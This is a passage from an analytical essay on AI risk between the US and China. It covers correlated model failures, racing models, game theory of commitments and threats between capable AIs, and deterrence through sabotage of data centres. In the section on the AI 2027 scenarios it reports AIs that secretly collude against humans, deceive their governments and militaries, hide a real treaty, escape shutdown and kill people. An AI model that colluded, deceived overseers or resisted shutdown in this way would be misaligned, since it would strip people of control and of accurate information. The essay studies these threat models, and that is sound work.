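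Rivalry may nevertheless produce some useful variety as a by-product. Without it, China might have bought most of its AI from American companies, leaving the world with fewer independent developers. American limits on chip exports may also push Chinese developers towards different hardware and designs. Kim and colleagues' finding about shared designs suggests that such differences would lower *r* somewhat, regardless of how the models answer questions about Taiwan.

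### When one failure is enough

The remaining quantity, *s*, depends heavily on the type of accident. If an American security agent got out of control and disrupted banks, engineers in Shanghai might use a Chinese system to find the flaw it was exploiting. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, a second model could perhaps speed up work on a vaccine, but it couldn't undo the release.

Open-weight models are particularly hard to contain, because nobody can recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not assess whether the answers were correct. A country's people remain exposed to a dangerous model that another country releases, however carefully their own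 country controls its models.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When anyone in a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, even if everyone means well. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Most think it too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

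The same arithmetic applies to governments as to two AI systems. Suppose each of several governments has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 19% with two governments and 41% with five. A release is less likely if the governments tend to make the same mistakes, because they are then more often all cautious at once. Variety among governments therefore raises this risk, even though variety helps protect a disease-monitoring network.

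Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that actors in this position be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. Such actors could discuss the decision first, or go along with what the group would choose. This is difficult for two rival states. If Beijing warned that a new American model was dangerous, officials in Washington might suspect an attempt to slow them down. They would find the warning even less persuasive if they already saw China's own AI as a propaganda tool.

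Distrust can also raise *s* after an accident. To contain a failure in the other country's system, a government needs to learn about it quickly and recognise it as a failure. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed on could help if they also settled what counts as an incident. Political divergence could therefore raise *s* while leaving *r* almost unchanged.

### Racing

Rivalry can also raise *p* directly, if developers skip precautions to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its ability minus its level of safety.

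A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. The variable *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *x*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *x* − *d*. The other team then gets a payoff of almost *x* − *d*, compared with (1 − *e*)*x* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *x* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as *d*/*e* without being overtaken, up to the maximum of 1.

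With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

Political alignment could matter because it affects how much each side would mind losing the race. Americans who expect a Chinese superintelligence to enforce the Communist Party's values have more reason to cut corners on safety than they would if both countries' systems shared their values. But much of the hostility between the two countries comes from competition for power, not from the values of their models.

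In the model, extra teams can also increase the danger, and the risk tends to rise as teams learn more about each other's abilities. Publishing test results that show two countries almost level could therefore make both less careful. Some monitoring may still be worthwhile, because verification could make it possible for countries to agree on precautions, which the teams in the model can't do.

A large lead is safe in this model because the leader can give up some of it to take precautions. That gives some support to Bessent's view that America should stay ahead, provided that American developers take those precautions and don't race each other. Chin and colleagues are more sceptical of such strategies, warning that arms races can increase the danger for everyone and that talk of an "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality.

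The model assumes that the first system is so powerful that nobody can contain its failure (*s* = 1). If progress were more gradual and each side could always contain the other's failures (*s* = 0), some racing would be tolerable. With no correlation between failures, each system's chance of failure could rise from 10% to about 32% before two systems became more dangerous than one careful one. With a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, it could rise only to about 19%.

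## Would far more capable AIs loyal to rival states bargain or fight?

If two countries race to build far more capable AI and both succeed, their systems may end up dealing with each other directly. An American AI that ran budgets and commanded drones would face a Chinese AI that did the same, each with orders to serve its own government. They would have good reasons to bargain, since a war would destroy things both wanted. But some of the abilities that would help them bargain would also help them extort, and they might agree to a deal that doesn't suit the people they are supposed to serve.

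Nobody can test systems that don't exist yet, so the evidence comes from game theory, philosophy and fictional scenarios, and is weaker than the evidence on chatbots.

### Better forecasts and firmer promises

States can end up at war because they disagree about who would win, or because they can't trust each other to keep a settlement. More capable AI might help with both problems.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from Powell of two countries, A and B, that both want a territory they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B on average. If both sides trusted a simulator in which A won 60% of wars, they could run it once and give the territory to the winner. A would then get 60 on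 average and B would get 40, which is 20 more for each than they would get from war.

The two governments would first have to agree on the simulator. Clifton points out that an argument over its assumptions could become another bargaining problem. Washington would hardly trust a simulator built in Beijing, especially if Chinese AI had a record of repeating official claims.

The loser would also have to accept the result. If B lost the simulated war, it would get nothing by keeping its word but an average of 20 by fighting. The simulator is therefore useful only if both sides can commit themselves to the result in advance.

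AI systems might be able to do this by inspecting each other's code. The standard illustration uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In Clifton's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both betray. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing.

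Tennenholtz (2004) had each player submit a program that could read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, both cooperate and lose 1. If one player switches programs, the other's program betrays them and they lose at least 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

An American and a Chinese AI would not have identical code, and neither government would be keen to show its AI to the other. Even if one side could read the other's code perfectly, that wouldn't prove the machine was running it. Clifton imagines two robots that each press a button to make their move, and asks how either could know that the other's program controlled the other's finger.

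Forethought is more hopeful. It suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible and let states negotiate with very little time and effort. That would remove a main cause of war, but it depends on inspection methods that nobody has yet developed.

### How different values leave room for trade

Moral trade can let both sides gain from having different values. In Forethought's simplest example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

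Two blocs could do the same. Suppose bloc A wants to mine the Moon, which bloc B considers sacred, and bloc B has factory farms, which bloc A considers cruel. If A left the Moon alone, A would lose 2 points on its own scale of value and B would gain 8 on B's scale. If B closed the farms, B would lose 3 and A would gain 9. If they exchange these concessions, A gains 7 overall and B gains 5. Neither has to change its mind about the Moon or the animals, and nobody has to compare the two scales.

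The long-run gains from bargaining could be enormous. Forethought imagines one group that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of society and another that wants as much happiness as possible in the universe. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups might also trade because they differ in patience or willingness to take risks. Sometimes they could share the same resources, for example by creating beings who were both very happy, to please one group, and very wise, to please the other.

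Trade works much less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. If each bloc values every extra galaxy as much as the last, and the two blocs would use it in incompatible ways, any galaxy that one gains is a loss to the other. Similar values can make bargaining harder. Forethought compares two people who worship different gods with a third who cares mainly about the environment. The worshippers have more in common with each other, but either could probably make a better bargain with the environmentalist.

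Today's Chinese and American models look more like the two worshippers. They give similar answers about private morality but disagree about who should have Taiwan. If their successors inherited this pattern, political alignment could lead them to quarrel over the same territory while giving them few differences in priorities that they could trade on to settle the dispute.

Trade also requires someone powerful to hold the values in question. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could bargain for their better treatment by giving up little, but only if it had something to offer. These arguments, among others, led William MacAskill, who wrote the essay with Fin Moorhouse, to raise his estimate of how much of its potential value the future will achieve if humanity survives. His estimate rose from under 1% to between 5% and 10%.

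### Threats, extortion and early commitments

An AI that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably wish she had never existed, whereas a moral trade leaves both sides glad they met.

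Clifton assigns payoffs to a threat of this kind. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Carrying out the threat after a refusal only makes the threatener worse off, so a sensible target can ignore the threat. But if the threatener has provably bound itself to follow through, the target gives in, because it would lose 10 by refusing and only 5 by giving in.

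The target could protect itself by committing first never to give in, since the threatener would then do best to make no threat. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other, and if both commit at about the same time, the threatener carries out the threat although neither side wanted that. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. In a version where a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, the winner gains 1 and a crash loses each driver 10, two players who follow the game's random strategy will each drive straight 10% of the time. They will crash in 1% of games, which would be a frightening rate if a crash meant nuclear war.

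Openness can help or hurt. A state that watches its rival closely may discover a dangerous commitment device before it is finished. But a commitment has little influence on a rival that can't see it, so secrecy removes part of the reason to make one.

A more careful AI could commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side refused a fair split. This avoids disaster if both sides judge fairness by the same rule. But if one AI divides a disputed seabed by historical claims and the other by present population, each may conclude that its state deserves 60%, and both would carry out their threats. AIs trained on rival national histories seem especially likely to disagree in this way.

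Another proposal is that the target adopt a surrogate goal, something it treats as valuable only so that others will threaten it instead of what the target really cares about. For example, an AI that protects a power grid might bind itself to respond to threats against a worthless metal disc exactly as it would to threats against the grid. If the disc is slightly easier to threaten, an extortionist should choose it, and if talks fail, the disc is destroyed and nobody loses electricity. The extortionist would have to believe that the AI will keep this commitment, and the target could still lose whatever it conceded to save the disc.

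AIs might not bargain as calmly as assumed so far. In experiments, people often reject an unfair share of a sum of money even though they then get nothing. Clifton suggests that AI systems might learn similar habits from training alongside other agents, and that human supervisors may overrule an AI because they have this habit themselves. An AI with this habit would carry out threats that a purely calculating AI would drop because carrying them out would harm its own interests.

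Forethought regards threats as a serious problem for its own hopeful argument. If suffering counts for more than happiness, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Actors with better values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they own to those who make them.

### Would many powerful AIs be safer than one?

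Once a single power has become dominant, it has no rival of comparable strength to fight. Clifton treats this as an initial reason to prefer one power to several, but notes that scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest. Many people have the opposite intuition, that a balance among several powers would stop any one of them from ruining the future.

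This second intuition is hard to justify for people whose values none of the powers share. Suppose one AI would turn every available resource into paperclips. Replacing it with three AIs that want paperclips, staples and drawing pins would leave humans no better off. The three AIs might divide the universe between them or compromise on a shared goal, but they would have no reason to include human welfare in that goal.

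A balance of power would help if at least one AI cared about people, or if the AIs gave some weight to what everyone else wanted. It might also help because rivals who have to live together sometimes develop useful customs, but nobody has given a very convincing account of how those customs would protect outsiders.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single AI being responsible. In one, a "flash war", two countries set up AI systems that detect an attack and automatically retaliate with everything they have, and a malfunction in one system kills everybody. In a second version, people make the final decision, but this doesn't help because the faulty system misinforms them.

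In another story, automated companies trade with each other so quickly that governments lose track of them. Three of the companies start covering the Earth with factories and, to avoid a war, agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Their agreement holds, but their factories use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, so making the AIs better at bargaining with each other would not have saved anyone. Critch attributes the harm to competitive pressure to produce, which would remain even if someone shut down one of the companies.

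### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicts such negotiations between an American and a Chinese AI. The two AIs make a deal in both of its endings. The endings differ in whether the American AI is misaligned, meaning that its safety alignment has failed and it pursues its own goals.

In the first ending, both AIs are misaligned. They secretly agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its country's armed forces that the other country is building terrifying weapons. After a huge arms build-up, they propose a peace treaty that would replace them both with a single jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 has inherited the two AIs' goals, but the governments believe it wants both countries to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

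In the second ending, the American company slows down and builds an AI that actually serves the committee in charge of it. The Chinese AI privately admits to the American AI that it cares nothing for China and asks what it would get for betraying the country. The two AIs divide up space according to their power. They also write a public treaty as a decoy and build Consensus-1, which runs on chips that can run nothing else, to enforce both agreements. The American AI reports all of this to the White House, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

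A 2026 follow-up, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, adds a third AI, an American system that escapes after its government decides to shut it down.

| Scenario | Which AIs serve their own side? | How the AIs divide space | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Neither | One successor serves both AIs | Nearly everyone dies |
| *AI 2027*, second ending | The American AI | Most to the American AI, the rest to the Chinese one | War is averted and Americans prosper, but Beijing's AI has betrayed it |
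| Follow-up | One American AI | 50% to the Chinese AI, 25% to the escaped AI, 25% to the loyal one | Humans survive under an American-led government but lose three-quarters of space |

In each case the AIs reach a bargain, but people benefit only if they have an AI that represents them. The Chinese government does badly in the last two because its AI is loyal only to itself. Even if that AI had been given years of political training, the training would not have protected the government.

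Neither scenario shows two AIs that both serve their own governments, which is the case that matters most here. The closest case in *AI 2027* comes earlier, when people still make the decisions. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen giving in or is sure that inspections would catch cheating. Later a trustworthy American AI sets out three options, including a compromise, and the president chooses to race for victory. A loyal AI would presumably carry out that choice. Any deal between loyal AIs would take their countries' people into account, but the AIs could also be as unwilling to compromise as their governments.

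Enforcing a deal could also be disruptive. In the follow-up, making enough of the special chips takes almost a year. In the meantime, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips.

These are stories, and their writers chose the events. The follow-up's writer was surprised to reach much the same ending as *AI 2027* after alternatives ran into problems, and he couldn't tell whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination. He also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and wrote the version in which it holds partly because that was easier to work out.

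### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects its rival to overtake it may not wait for a deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on the fear of being overtaken, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it can threaten its rivals' security, while a state that loses control of one endangers every country, including its own. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and knowing this may be enough to stop a state from trying to build one. This reasoning does not depend on the superintelligence's views on disputes such as Taiwan, though a rival that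 expected it to have hostile values would have more reason to sabotage the project.

A threat of sabotage is more believable than the threat in Clifton's example, because wrecking a data centre would delay the project the attacker fears. In Clifton's example, carrying out the threat achieved nothing once the target had refused.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a range of escalating attacks, from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. It says a regime of mutual sabotage may be the default, since countries have often sabotaged one another's military projects. The regime is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. Governments could deliberately improve both abilities, but letting a rival see their data centres would also help it target them.

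*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race because deterrence would slow both countries down, but it identifies a serious weakness. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other quiet sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike on a data centre, which could lead to nuclear war. A state might also strike before its rival had finished strengthening its defences.

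In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that governments can't avoid threats of sabotage but can add measures that make those threats less likely to cause a war. This is a fair answer to anyone who hopes the problem will go away, but it doesn't show that the measures would work in time.

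Sabotage may also fail to deter. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow the Chinese project by 25% and later by 40%, but both countries keep racing. In the follow-up, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if the United States continues. The threats lead the United States to negotiate, but two of the AIs that encouraged them were hoping for a war.

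Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a way to gain time than as a permanent arrangement. The inspections a state would need to decide when to attack could also confirm that its rival was keeping to an agreed limit, which would make an attack unnecessary.

### Facts, loyalties or final values?

Disagreement about political history would probably matter least to far more capable AIs. An AI capable of running a country's defences would need an accurate picture of the world, even if it gave the public a false account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Qwen3 already seems to have learned some of the facts it denies. The facts that could cause a war are about military strength and whether an AI is safe, and governments may refuse to believe them for political reasons. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American diplomats correctly warn that the Chinese AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove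 it if they can examine its parameters. China suspects a trick and refuses.

Loyalty matters more than capability because it determines whose interests an AI defends. Two AIs loyal to rival states would inherit their governments' rivalry, including the fear of being overtaken. They could still bargain if each could verify the other's promises, since loyalty to China doesn't require the ruin of the United States. AIs loyal to no one might reach an agreement faster but exclude people from it.

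In the long run, what matters most is whether the two AIs' final values, the things they want for their own sake, can be satisfied together. An AI that wanted China to be secure and prosperous could settle with one that wanted the same for America, even if they never agreed about Taiwan's past. They would have far less to offer each other if each wanted to fill every reachable galaxy with its own country's way of life, even if they agreed on every historical fact.
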